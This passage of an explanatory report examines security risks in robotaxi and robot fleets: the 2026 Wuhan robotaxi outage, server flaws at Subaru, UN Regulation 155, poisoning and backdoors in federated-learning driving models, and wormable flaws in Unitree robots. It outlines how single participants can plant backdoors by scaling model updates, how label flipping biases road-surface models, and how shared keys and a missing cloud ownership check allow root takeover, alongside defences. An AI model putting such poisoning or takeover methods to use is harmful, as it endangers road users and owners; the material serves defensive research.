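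Another passenger saw a message on the car's screen saying that the driving system had a fault and staff would arrive in five minutes. Ten minutes later nobody had come. The passenger pressed the SOS button, and a customer service worker blamed a network fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), which republished a Chinese newspaper report.

Outside experts also suspected the network. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping together suggested a breakdown in communication with the servers more than a fault in the driving software. By July, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, was stating as fact that the cars had lost contact with the cloud and stopped as a safety measure, though it named no official source.

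A lost connection is the most plausible explanation because it fits what both passengers heard. But a faulty software update or a bad map could also stop many cars at once, and a customer service worker may not know the cause.

### The official response in China

On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. In early September, FintecDaily reported that they still had not done so and that Baidu had not explained what it had repaired.

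In August, Apollo Go updated the risk notice that passengers accept when they book. The notice now lists network faults, communication failures, hacking and power failures as known risks. This list is so broad that it gives little information about what happened in March.

The government reacted more strongly than its public statements suggested. According to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), three national agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own safety, and China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles. The suspension kept companies from adding cars to their fleets, starting new tests or expanding to other cities. Bloomberg's report of the suspension relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous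 vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

Apollo Go suspended its entire Wuhan service on 1 April. Bloomberg's sources later said that the authorities had finished an industry-wide review in late June and that some cities were gradually issuing permits again. By 3 August, passengers could book cars in three Wuhan districts, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Some users in one of these districts waited a long time without getting a car.

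### Is it safer to stop?

Stopping when unsure makes sense for a single car at a dark intersection, because misjudging cross traffic could kill somebody, while a minute's wait barely inconveniences other drivers. Stopping is harder to justify on a fast road. Videos from Wuhan appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis, and passengers had to choose between staying in a traffic lane and walking across one.

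When an automated car cannot continue, it should reach a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Smith has argued for years that the industry standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. In his view, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably level 3, which still needs a person to take over, rather than level 4, which can handle such situations itself.

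Zhu also said that the Wuhan cars should have been able to pull over. Lu's car left the main carriageway, but only after its SOS system responded. The car could therefore still drive at that point, although it may have needed the restored connection to do so.

The harm grows faster than the number of robotaxis that stop, because stopped cars block one another, delay the vehicles sent to help and need the same recovery crews. If ten crews each need 20 minutes to reach and move a car, they can clear ten cars in 20 minutes but need more than three hours to clear 100. In San Francisco, firefighters and police did some of this work. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, said they were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles" (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

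A car that has lost its server, unlike one that does not understand the road ahead, can usually drive to the roadside or a car park before it stops, because its sensors still work. Under China's draft safety standard for automated driving, completed in June 2026, a car must respond reasonably using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to the 凤凰网科技 commentary. A rule like this would have helped in Wuhan if the cause was a lost connection. In San Francisco the connection worked but the answers came late, so a car would also need a time limit after which it treats the help as unavailable.

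Requesting confirmation less often also carries a risk, because some requests presumably prevent mistakes. How many depends on how often staff tell a car not to go, and Waymo's filing does not give that figure. Without it, nobody outside the company can judge whether the cars are as safe at dark signals now as when they requested confirmation more often.

San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to scale their emergency plans to the size of their fleets and test those plans with the city. It also wants data on where cars stopped and for how long, which Waymo treats as confidential. Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the new rules needed to address. The city has the better argument, because a help centre that copes with 800 cars may fail with 2,000, and only the operator can see how close the centre is to its limit.

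An attacker could exploit a rule that makes cars stop, as with the fallback behaviours described earlier. Cutting the connection to the servers, or flooding the help centre with requests, might stop a whole fleet. An attacker with access to the servers would have more options.

### The Subaru staff portal

A flaw in one of Subaru's servers had effects similar to those of the Kia flaw described earlier. *Hacking Subaru* (January 2025) describes how the security researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah got into a website that Subaru employees used to manage Starlink, the company's connected-car service. It is unrelated to SpaceX's Starlink satellites.

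The website did not properly check that a person resetting an employee's password was that employee. It also enforced a second login check only in the user's browser, where the user could remove it. The researchers could therefore take over an employee's account, and the server then treated their commands as genuine.

The account gave access to customers and connected cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. The researchers gave no exact number, but *Wired* magazine put it in the millions. With a customer's name and postcode, or just a number plate, the researchers could find a car, lock or unlock it, and start or stop it remotely. They could also see where it had been over the past year, to within 5 metres, along with the owner's address and emergency contacts. When they tested this on a friend's car, with permission, the friend received no notification.

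The remote commands did not include steering, accelerating or braking, and the billing records did not show full credit card numbers. Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours of the report in November 2024, and the researchers said nobody had used it maliciously. The fix kept outsiders from taking over accounts this way, but employees could still look up location histories, as could an attacker who stole an employee's login by other means.

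A Subaru's driver can ignore anything the server does once on the road, but a robotaxi takes its destination from a server and may wait for a remote worker's permission to move. A similar flaw in a robotaxi company's staff portal could therefore let an attacker send cars to the wrong place or keep them waiting, even if the portal had no steering or brake controls. The harm would depend on which instructions the cars rejected and how many cars one account could command.

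### What UN Regulation 155 requires

UN Regulation No. 155 covers the servers that support a car as well as V2X messages. Before a manufacturer can get a new type of vehicle approved, it must obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning its procedures for finding and handling risks. The certificate lasts up to three years.

The regulation's annex lists several threats to back-end servers. Employees may abuse their access, outsiders may break in and use the server to attack cars, and an attack may shut down a service that cars rely on. The manufacturer must apply security controls against misuse and unauthorised access. If a server is critical to a service, there must also be a way to recover from an outage.

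Manufacturers must also show how they manage risks from suppliers and service providers, which would include a company that hosts their servers. They must continually monitor for attacks, including attacks on cars already on the road, and keep enough data to analyse those attacks. At least once a year, they must report the results to the authority that approved the vehicle.

The regulation applies only where governments have adopted it. The European Union has required it for new cars, vans, lorries and buses since July 2024, and Japan also applies it. The United States and China do not take part in the UN agreement behind it, so it did not cover the fleets in San Francisco or Wuhan. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. China has its own mandatory cybersecurity standard, which took effect for new vehicle types in January 2026.

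Much of the regulation depends on the manufacturer's judgement and the authority's willingness to question it. Manufacturers must deal with threats within a "reasonable" time, but the text sets no deadline in days. It also doesn't specify how reliable a server must be, how many cars one employee's account may control, or what a car should do when the server stops responding. This flexibility allows one rule to cover both a family car and a robotaxi, but two approved manufacturers can offer very different protection as a result.

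A certified manufacturer can still have flaws in its systems, because the certificate only shows that it has procedures for finding them. Japan already applied the regulation when Curry and Shah got into Subaru's portal, and their access covered Japanese customers.

The regulation also covers only attacks, not ordinary overload. A manufacturer could meet every requirement and still have too few people to answer requests from its cars during a power cut.

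## Poisoned updates in a model trained by a whole fleet

The cars in a fleet often run the same trained model. If they also supply its training data, one compromised car can affect how all the others drive. An attacker poisons the training by contributing false data or false changes to the model, and the operator then sends the altered model to every vehicle as the next version.

### How a fleet learns together

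In the simplest arrangement, cars upload their recordings and a server trains the model on them. The operator can look at the recordings and remove any that seem wrong. In federated learning, the recordings stay in the cars. The server sends the current model to some of the cars, and each car trains it briefly on its own data. The car then sends back only the changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The server combines these changes, usually by averaging them, and sends out the new model for the next round.

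Liu and Papadimitratos (2026), in *FedTrident*, give several reasons for keeping the data in the cars. Privacy laws restrict the collection of personal data, raw images take up a lot of bandwidth, and the cars' computers would otherwise go unused. Training together can also produce a better model. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, simulated cars that learned when to brake and accelerate. A car that trained alone avoided collisions in 89% of test scenarios, while ten cars that trained together avoided them in every scenario.

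The server receives only numbers, so it cannot check whether a car trained on real recordings with correct labels. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see the sum of all the changes but not any single car's contribution. As with V2X messages, a valid certificate doesn't solve this problem.

In some designs, cars exchange model updates directly with their neighbours instead of through a server. In tests for *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), false labels in some cars' training data gradually corrupted models several hops away. The tests favoured the attacker by poisoning the cars with the most accurate models, and a real attacker may not know which cars those are.

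### What an attacker might want

Attackers can poison a model for different purposes:

- **General sabotage** makes the model less accurate on all kinds of input.
- **A backdoor** makes the model fail only when a chosen trigger appears, such as an unusual object at the roadside.
- **A bias** makes the model misjudge one kind of situation, such as a flooded road, without any trigger.

General sabotage is the easiest to notice because it lowers accuracy in ordinary tests. A backdoor may not affect those tests, since they are unlikely to contain the trigger. A bias shows up clearly only if the operator measures accuracy separately for the affected situation.

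Testing is harder still for a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop so that the car can compare possible actions. *Poster: FedWM-Guard* (2026) describes attacks that keep the prediction for the next step accurate but corrupt predictions several steps ahead. Testing only the next step would not detect such an attack, which could, for example, make an obstacle vanish from later predictions after a trigger in the route, the map or a V2X message.

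### The backdoor experiments of 2018

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that a single participant could plant a backdoor in a single round by manipulating the model update it sends. Earlier attackers had only poisoned training data, which works poorly in federated learning because averaging cancels out most of one participant's contribution.

The server in their experiments calculated each new model as

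G′ = G + (η/n) × Σ(Lᵢ − G),

where G is the current model, Lᵢ is the model returned by participant i, n is the total number of participants and η sets how strongly each round changes the model. In the image test, n was 100 and η was 1, so each participant's change counted for one hundredth. The attacker made the malicious change 100 times larger to compensate. Late in training, the honest changes nearly cancel one another out, so the new model is almost identical to the attacker's.

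The image test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The server chose ten participants at random in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes or cars in front of a striped wall. After one malicious contribution, the model did so almost 100% of the time, and its accuracy on other pictures did not change.

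The backdoors weakened over the following rounds as honest participants kept training. The green-car backdoor faded faster than the striped-wall one, possibly because honest participants had pictures more like the green cars. An attacker who controlled 1% of the participants could keep a backdoor about as effective as an attacker who controlled 20% but only poisoned their data could. In a second test, on predicting the next word, controlling 8 of about 80,000 participants was enough to reach an average backdoor accuracy of 50%.

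Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave a road-sign example, though they did not test driving. Suppose an attacker wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. With a backdoor in the model, every car running it would make that mistake wherever the advertisement appeared, and the attacker would not have to alter hundreds of billboards.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes repeated smaller contributions as more realistic in practical systems than replacing the whole model, though a lone attacker's backdoor may still fade.

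### How the server can limit one car's influence

Suppose ten cars each send a change to the same weight. Nine honest cars send 1 and a compromised car sends −20. The average is (9 − 20)/10 = −1.1, so one car has reversed the direction of learning. Several other ways of combining the changes prevent this:

- The median takes the middle value for each weight.
- The trimmed mean discards a set number of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest.
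- Krum compares whole updates, meaning all of a car's changes together. It keeps the single update that is closest to its nearest neighbours and discards the others.
- Norm bounding shrinks any update that exceeds a size limit, then averages them all.

These rules can also suppress an honest car's update. Suppose one car drives in snow while nine drive on dry roads. A weight that matters only in snow needs to rise by 5, but the other nine cars send 0 because their data doesn't involve snow.

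| Rule | Nine honest cars send 1, a compromised car sends −20 | Nine cars on dry roads send 0, an honest car in snow sends 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −1.1 | 0.5 |
| Norm bounding with a limit of 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Median | 1 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, one value removed at each end | 1 | 0 |
| Krum | 1 | 0 |

The server receives only the numbers in each update, and updates from a compromised car and from a car in snow both differ from the rest. The median, trimmed mean and Krum therefore remove the false update along with everything the fleet could have learned about snow. More training does not help if cars in snow are a small minority in every round.

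*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared these rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 participants whose data differed. Averaging, norm bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy, the median 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. A variant of Krum that averages several updates reached 86.2%. Most of these rules therefore seem to reduce accuracy only slightly, but overall accuracy can hide failures on rare cases. If 1% of test images show snow, a model that gets all of them wrong loses at most one percentage point.

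The median, trimmed mean and Krum also require the server to have access to each car's update, so they do not work with ordinary secure aggregation. An operator that uses these defences gives up some of the privacy that federated learning was meant to provide.

### A driving policy that no longer brakes

Zhang and colleagues measured how poisoning affected driving itself, in a simulator based on drone recordings of a motorway in Baltimore. The learned policy controlled the acceleration of the middle three cars in a line of five, using the gaps, speeds and accelerations of neighbouring cars. Ten participants, two of them malicious, trained the policy over 2,000 rounds. The researchers then tested it in more than 50,000 scenarios, leaving out those in which a crash was unavoidable.

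The table shows the share of scenarios without a collision for some of the attacks. In the "random" attack, the malicious cars sent large random numbers. In MinMax, they kept their updates no further from any honest update than the honest ones were from each other. MinSum set a similar limit on the total distance to all the honest updates. The adaptive attacker knew every honest update and the server's rule for combining them.

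| Attack | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | SecApp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 14% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MinMax | 13% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| MinSum | 10% | 14% | 100% | 9% | 100% |
| Adaptive | 14% | 11% | 7% | 14% | 100% |

Plain averaging failed against every attack. In one run with the adaptive attack, the leading car braked sharply and the car behind it kept accelerating until they collided. The median, trimmed mean and Krum each stopped some attacks but failed completely against others, so a defence that stops one attack may offer no protection against another.

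SecApp, the researchers' own defence, first picks the most central of the updates that are close to more than half of all the updates. It then measures how far this central update is from the previous round's combined update. SecApp averages all the cars' updates that differ from the previous combined update by no more than a set multiple of that distance. It wrongly rejected at most 3.8% of honest updates and kept the collision-free rate at 100% when four of the ten participants were malicious, but it failed when more than half were.

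SecApp's perfect scores depend on choosing two settings well: the closeness limit and the permitted multiple. With a closeness limit ten times stricter, the collision-free rate fell to 82% even without an attack. With a limit ten times looser, the rate under the adaptive attack fell to 36%. Making the permitted multiple ten times larger had a similar effect. An operator would have to find suitable settings for its own fleet without knowing which attack to expect.

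The attacks in the table would also be easy to discover before release, and no operator would knowingly deploy a policy that crashes in 86% of scenarios. The three backdoors that the researchers tested would be easy to discover too. With plain averaging, the triggers worked in 82% to 90% of cases, but the policy avoided collisions in only 14% to 27% of scenarios. A well-hidden backdoor would have left normal driving intact. The experiment shows that two malicious participants out of ten can ruin the training of a driving policy, but not that they can get a dangerous policy past a basic test.

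### Flooded roads classified as dry

Liu and Papadimitratos studied a bias that is harder to notice. Their model uses camera images to classify the road surface, so that a car can slow down before it reaches water or ice. They simulated 100 vehicles with real road images, and the server chose 20 of them in each of 60 rounds. The 30 malicious vehicles left their images unchanged but labeled a dangerous surface as a safer one, for example "dry" instead of "water".

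Across six networks and three tasks, the model mistook the dangerous surface for the chosen safe one in about 5% of cases without an attack and about 41% with the attack and plain averaging. Accuracy over all surfaces fell from 80% to 71%.

The damage was harder to notice in a test with 27 classes. The attackers labelled wet mud as smooth, dry asphalt. One network then made this mistake in 30% of cases, up from 0.2%, but its overall accuracy fell by only about one point, from 60.6% to 59.5%. An operator checking only overall accuracy could easily have dismissed the drop as normal variation.

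In further tests, the attackers changed their labels during training. They labelled water as "wet", a small error, for the first ten rounds and then switched to "dry". The table gives the results for one network.

| Defence | Water recognised correctly | Water classified as dry | Accuracy over all surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, average | 76% | 3% | 86% |
| Average | 37% | 37% | 79% |
| Median | 49% | 23% | 81% |
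| Trimmed mean | 52% | 27% | 82% |
| Krum | 3% | 67% | 65% |
| FedTrident | 79% | 3% | 85% |

Krum, which selects the update with the closest neighbours, did worse than using no defence. That update is probably often malicious, because cars on different roads send different honest updates, while attackers who change the same label send similar ones.

FedTrident, the researchers' defence, uses this similarity to identify the attackers. It finds the two classes whose weights change most and differ most between cars, since these are probably the true and false labels. It then sorts the cars into two groups by their changes to those weights and discards the group whose changes are more alike.

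Each car also has a rating that starts at 0.8. An accepted update adds 0.05, while consecutive rejections subtract 0.15, then 0.30, then 0.45. If FedTrident rejects a new car three times in a row, the car's rating drops below zero and it is permanently removed from training.

The study measured how often the model misread test images. It doesn't show how many crashes those errors would cause, because a car that mistakes water for a dry road may still slow down when its wheels slip or when it detects other cars braking.

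### How many cars would an attacker need?

In both 2026 experiments, the attacker controls 20% to 30% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that such shares are unrealistic for large systems. Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach 25%.

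The team tested much smaller shares of malicious participants on three datasets. When 0.1% of participants trained on poisoned data, models combined by plain averaging lost between 0.1 and 2 percentage points of accuracy. With simple defences such as norm bounding, accuracy usually fell by less than one point even when 1% of participants were malicious. The team concluded that complicated defences add little protection, and found that limiting how much data each participant can contribute is effective against poisoned data.

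The paper's results on attackers who manipulate the model changes directly are less reassuring. With plain averaging, attackers who controlled only 0.01% of participants lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 points. A loss of that size may be tolerable for a keyboard but not for a car. According to the paper, plain averaging was also the only rule in practical use at the time.

The study measured only general sabotage, so it does not rule out backdoors or biases. The 2018 word-prediction backdoor also needed only 0.01% of participants, though the size of their updates was not limited. With a limit, an attacker would gain nothing by making an update 100 times larger, but could still send smaller malicious updates over many rounds.

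Car fleets are also much smaller than Gboard's user base. In a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, 0.1% is three cars, which an attacker might reach through a repair workshop. 30% is 900 cars, which an attacker could hardly compromise one at a time, but a shared software flaw could expose them all. The Kia and Subaru server flaws described earlier affected many cars at once, although they did not give access to training software. The sceptical argument is therefore strongest when an attacker has to compromise each car separately.

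The newer experiments do not settle the question, because none used shares of attackers as small as Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Defences designed for many attackers may even cause problems when there are few. FedTrident always sorts the cars into two groups and treats one as malicious. If 0.1% of cars are malicious and the server picks 20, there is a 98% chance that all 20 are honest. FedTrident would still discard some of them, and could eventually exclude honest cars that happen to send similar updates. In tests without attackers, the model stayed accurate, but its accuracy does not show how many honest cars were excluded.

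### Testing, staged release and rollback

An operator can still stop a poisoned model after training. In their review of cloud-assisted control, Ali and colleagues recommend treating cloud-trained models as safety-relevant software that needs "validation, rollback, and audit". They list trustworthy update pipelines for AI as an open problem in the field.

The review also ranks evidence for a system's safety, with mathematical analysis and simulation at the bottom, then tests on real hardware, and field trials and certified services at the top. Both 2026 defences are still near the bottom because they have worked only in simulated fleets.

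Validation should measure the model's performance in each dangerous situation separately. In the 27-class test, a check on wet mud alone would have revealed the bias. The test images must come from a source that the fleet cannot alter, or an attacker could poison them too. Even a thorough test is unlikely to find a backdoor, because the operator does not know the trigger.

In a staged release, the operator gives a new model to a few cars first and to the rest only if no problems appear. Suppose a fleet has 3,000 cars that each drive 300 kilometres a day. If 30 of them test a new model for a week, those 30 cars cover 63,000 kilometres in total.

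| Dangerous errors caused by the new model | Expected errors in the trial week | Chance that the trial shows none | Expected errors per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10,000 km | 6.3 | 0.2% | 90 |
| One per million km | 0.06 | 94% | 0.9 |
| Only when a trigger appears | 0 | 100% | 0 until an attacker uses the trigger |

A staged release therefore works well against general sabotage but can miss a bias that appears only in rare conditions. The operator is more likely to catch such a bias by sending the first cars to places with snow, floods or bad roads. A longer trial would also help, but it would delay safety fixes in the same update. Even a long trial will not reveal a backdoor if its trigger never appears.

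Rolling back to an earlier version is quick if each car keeps the previous model, but that model may already be poisoned. FedTrident includes an optional check that discards a new model if its recognition of the dangerous surface drops by more than 10 points in one round. Like the filter that accepted a slow drift in GPS position, this check could miss an attack that does a little damage each round. Comparing every new model with one fixed, trusted version would make a gradual decline easier to see.

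FedTrident can also remove a car's past influence without returning to an old model. It keeps a running total of each car's accepted changes and, when it excludes a car, subtracts that car's share from the current model. The removal is approximate because honest cars have since trained on the poisoned version, and their updates may carry some of its errors. In tests, this step raised correct recognition of the dangerous surface by a further 4.8 percentage points on average.

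To choose a safe version of the model to restore, the operator needs a record of which cars contributed to each version. It also needs to know which version every car is running, since some cars may have missed an update. Cars should check a rollback order as strictly as a new model, because an attacker could otherwise use a rollback to bring back a version with a known flaw.

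## Robots that can infect other robots

A poisoned model reaches a fleet through its operator's server, but malicious software can also pass directly from one robot to another by radio. Researchers have twice found flaws that would allow this in robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published the first attack, UniPwn, in September 2025. Olivier Laflamme published the second, which targets the G1 EDU version of Unitree's humanoid, in August 2026. Both attacks start over Bluetooth Low Energy, the short-range radio that owners use to set up a new robot.

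### One key for every robot

A new robot has no network connection, so its owner uses a phone to send it a Wi-Fi network's name and password over Bluetooth. Unitree encrypted these messages, but it built the same key into every robot, and Makris had published that key in July 2025. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, anyone with the key could pass as an authenticated user.

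The robot also inserted the Wi-Fi name and password into a system command without checking them, so an attacker could use those fields to run other commands as root, the account with full control of the computer. A separate secret key for each robot would have kept strangers from reaching the unchecked input. Even with a shared key, a stranger could have changed the robot's Wi-Fi settings but not taken it over if the robot had checked the input.

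The flaws affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a disclosure by the Austin, Texas, hacker group AHA!, reports that all of these robots with current firmware were exposed at the time.

### How the cloud unlocked other people's robots

Each G1 robot had its own key, so the 2026 attack on the G1 did not depend on a shared one. The robot stored an encrypted copy of its key that only Unitree's cloud could decrypt, and gave the copy to any nearby device that requested it. This was unsafe only because the cloud would decrypt the key for people other than the robot's owner.

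During set-up, Unitree's phone app sent the encrypted copy to the cloud and received the key. The server checked that the request came from a logged-in account, but not that the account owned the robot. Accounts were free, so a stranger within Bluetooth range could obtain the key to someone else's G1. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes Laflamme's finding that the same key protected the signalling for the robot's WebRTC connection, which carries live media.

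The key gave access to the Wi-Fi set-up program, where Laflamme found a buffer overflow. The program could write more data than its reserved memory held, which let an attacker run commands as root. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes a second, independent flaw in the robot's chatbot software. The chatbot did not properly check where it saved uploaded files, so someone on the robot's local network could also gain root access.

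The missing ownership check in the cloud removed a protection in the robot. Giving strangers an encrypted key was reasonable only if the cloud refused to decrypt it for them, because anyone with the decrypted key could exploit the bug in the set-up program. A security review that covered only the robot could have concluded that its key was safe.

### What "wormable" means

A flaw is wormable if malicious software on one captured machine can find and take over the next without any human action. Many serious flaws are not wormable, for example because the victim has to open a file or the attacker has to adapt the attack to each machine. Unitree's robots all had the same kind of radio and software, so a worm on a captured robot could use its Bluetooth to attack others.

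An infected robot can also move and spread the infection beyond its original radio range. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* gives UniPwn's range as about 30 metres. AHA! describes a scenario in which an attacker captures a robot during a police operation and walks it towards other robots, which it then infects.

Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only rebooted a robot, and they inferred from the flaw that an infection could spread between robots. Laflamme tested this, but with only two G1s in one room. No outbreak among Unitree robots has been publicly documented. The title of Rescana's *Critical Active Exploitation Alert* suggests that attackers were already using the 2026 flaws, but its summary describes what the flaws make possible. An infection could also go unnoticed, since few owners are likely to inspect their robots' software.

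### When an infection grows or dies out

Suppose a captured robot meets c other robots before someone cleans it, and takes over each with probability p. On average, it captures

R = c × p

new robots. If R is above 1, each round of infections tends to be larger than the last. If R is below 1, the infection dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − R) robots, including the first.

If a share v of the robots have a patch that always works, R falls to c × p × (1 − v). The infection therefore shrinks once v exceeds 1 − 1/(c × p). The figures in the table are invented.

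| Robots met | Success per contact | Share patched | R | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0% | 2 | Grows to 31 robots after four rounds |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 1.5 | Grows to 13 robots after four rounds |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 0.8 | Dies out after about 5 robots |
| 4 | 20% | 0% | 0.8 | Dies out after about 5 robots |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 2 | Grows to 31 robots after four rounds |

Patching 60% of the robots is enough if each meets four others, but if each meets ten, more than 80% need the patch. Chance also matters when few robots are infected. In the first row, the infection has about a 9% chance of dying out by itself, even though R is 2.

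Contacts in a laboratory can last for hours, which gives a captured robot many attempts. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 89%. Repeated attempts do not help against a robot with a working patch.

The formula assumes that captured robots keep meeting new ones. If ten robots share a laboratory, the infection can quickly reach all ten but then cannot spread further until one of them leaves, for example for a repair or a trade fair. Suppose each captured robot has a 20% chance of visiting another such laboratory before someone cleans the robot, and every visit starts a new infection there. Ten captured robots make two visits on average, so the infection spreads from laboratory to laboratory. If half the robots in each laboratory have the patch, the five captured ones make one visit on average, which is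 exactly the threshold.

This pattern probably matches how G1s are deployed better than a warehouse full of robots would. About three quarters of the humanoids Unitree sold in 2025 went to academic and research organisations or independent developers, according to figures cited by Humanoid Guide.

Slow cleaning raises R because each captured robot has time to encounter more robots. Makris warned that malicious software could block a robot's firmware updates without the owner knowing, which would keep the robot infectious for longer.

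Every G1 depended on the same cloud server, so one missing ownership check exposed them all to the 2026 attack. That shared dependence also let Unitree lower p for every robot at once. When it added the check to its server, the demonstrated attack stopped working even on robots that had not installed an update. Makris and Finisterre's attack needed no server, so only a change to each robot could stop it.

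### What an intruder could change

Laflamme gained root access to the computer that controls the G1's movement. He writes that an intruder could use this access to spy through the cameras and microphones, replace the robot's image-recognition models or plant backdoors in them, and alter its perception and movement logic. An intruder could also disable collision detection and other safety checks on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

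These uses are inferences from the root access, which was demonstrated. Some follow almost directly, because a root user can replace any ordinary file on the computer, including a trained model. It would take more work to build a replacement model that lets the robot walk normally and fails only when the attacker chooses. Disabling a safety check would be easy if the check runs as software on the same computer, but a limit built into a separate motor controller might survive.

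An attacker who replaces the model on the robot also avoids the main difficulty of poisoning its training, which is getting false data past the maker's checks. The maker could test its own copy thoroughly and find nothing wrong. To detect the change, someone would have to check the copy on the robot, using software that the attacker could not alter.

A captured robot can attack other computers too. For *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) installed an AI agent on a G1 and had it look for weaknesses in Unitree's servers. The agent mapped the connections available from inside the robot and prepared attacks. The servers rejected its anonymous login attempts, and the researchers did not let it try the logins it had prepared with the robot's own certificates.

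### A status report every 300 seconds

The same researchers recorded ten minutes of traffic from an uncompromised G1 on 9 September 2025 to see what it sends to its maker. The robot sent a status message of about 4.6 kilobytes to remote servers every five minutes. The messages contained battery readings, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, a list of active software services and the computer's load. The researchers say the robot sent this data without notifying its user or asking for consent, which may violate European privacy law.

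It is less clear whether the robot also sent sound or pictures. The abstract of the full technical report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* by Mayoral-Vilches (2025), lists audio and visual data among the data the robot transmitted, but in the shorter paper Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that their limited inspection could not confirm this. They found that the robot's internal network carried audio, video and laser scans, and that its software could stream video to a cloud service.

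The reported data rates don't settle the question either. A 4.6-kilobyte message every 300 seconds averages about 120 bits per second, but the paper gives the traffic to the two servers as 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second, which together is more than 11,000 times higher. Either the robot sent much more than the status messages, or the rates describe short bursts. The paper does not explain the difference, and ten minutes of traffic includes only two or three status messages.

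Unitree replied that its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only if the user allows it. According to the technology site Pandaily, the company said connected robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's region. The recorded messages largely fit this description, since joint temperatures and battery readings could reasonably count as health status, but they do not show whether users knowingly agreed to send the data.

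Mayoral-Vilches founded a robot security company, and the paper recommends the type of AI security software the company develops. But it also calls the G1's security the most mature its authors had seen in a commercial robot. This suggests other makers' robots may have similar or worse flaws that nobody has looked for.

### How Unitree responded

Unitree was slow to deal with UniPwn. The researchers first contacted the company on 14 May 2025. According to AHA!, Unitree said on 20 July that a fix might take years, and it stopped replying that month. The researchers went public on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! found on 7 October that recent updates did not fix the flaw it had recorded.

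Makris already distrusted Unitree because of an earlier case. In April 2025, Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reported that the company had shipped its Go1 robot dogs with an apparent backdoor that let anyone spy on their owners. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that such flaws were either deliberate or due to sloppy development, and that both were equally bad.

Unitree's handling of security reports then improved. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) describes reporting one flaw in the Go2 at the end of October 2025 and a second on 3 November. Unitree replied to the first message within a day, reproduced both flaws and opened an official reporting programme on 19 November. It released patches in February 2026, but told him it would probably leave one flaw unpatched in the Go2's EDU version because of its customers' needs. Laflamme praised the security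 team but thought it needed more staff. His confidential report also reached a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory, who posted it publicly, apparently by mistake.

The company also responded quickly to the G1 report, adding the ownership check to its cloud within about two months and paying Laflamme $5,000, including $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack. But when he published his findings on 27 August 2026, the robot still accepted the first Bluetooth messages without pairing, and the buffer overflow remained. The Hacker News reported that owners could still obtain the keys to their own robots from the cloud. If a university registered ten robots to one account, someone who stole its login might therefore get all ten keys. Any key an attacker obtained before the cloud fix could also still work.

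A later firmware version may have closed these gaps. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity agency, lists G1 EDU firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, and it blocks the attack, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). As of 4 December, Laflamme had not checked the fix himself. His total reward had risen to $6,700.

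Robots can remain unpatched after a fix is released. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) includes an image of the YouTuber Benn Jordan running commands on a Unitree robot dog through the Wi-Fi password field. The image appeared in May 2026, eight months after Makris and Finisterre had published a flaw of the same kind. The robot may have been running old firmware.

### Which link each defence breaks

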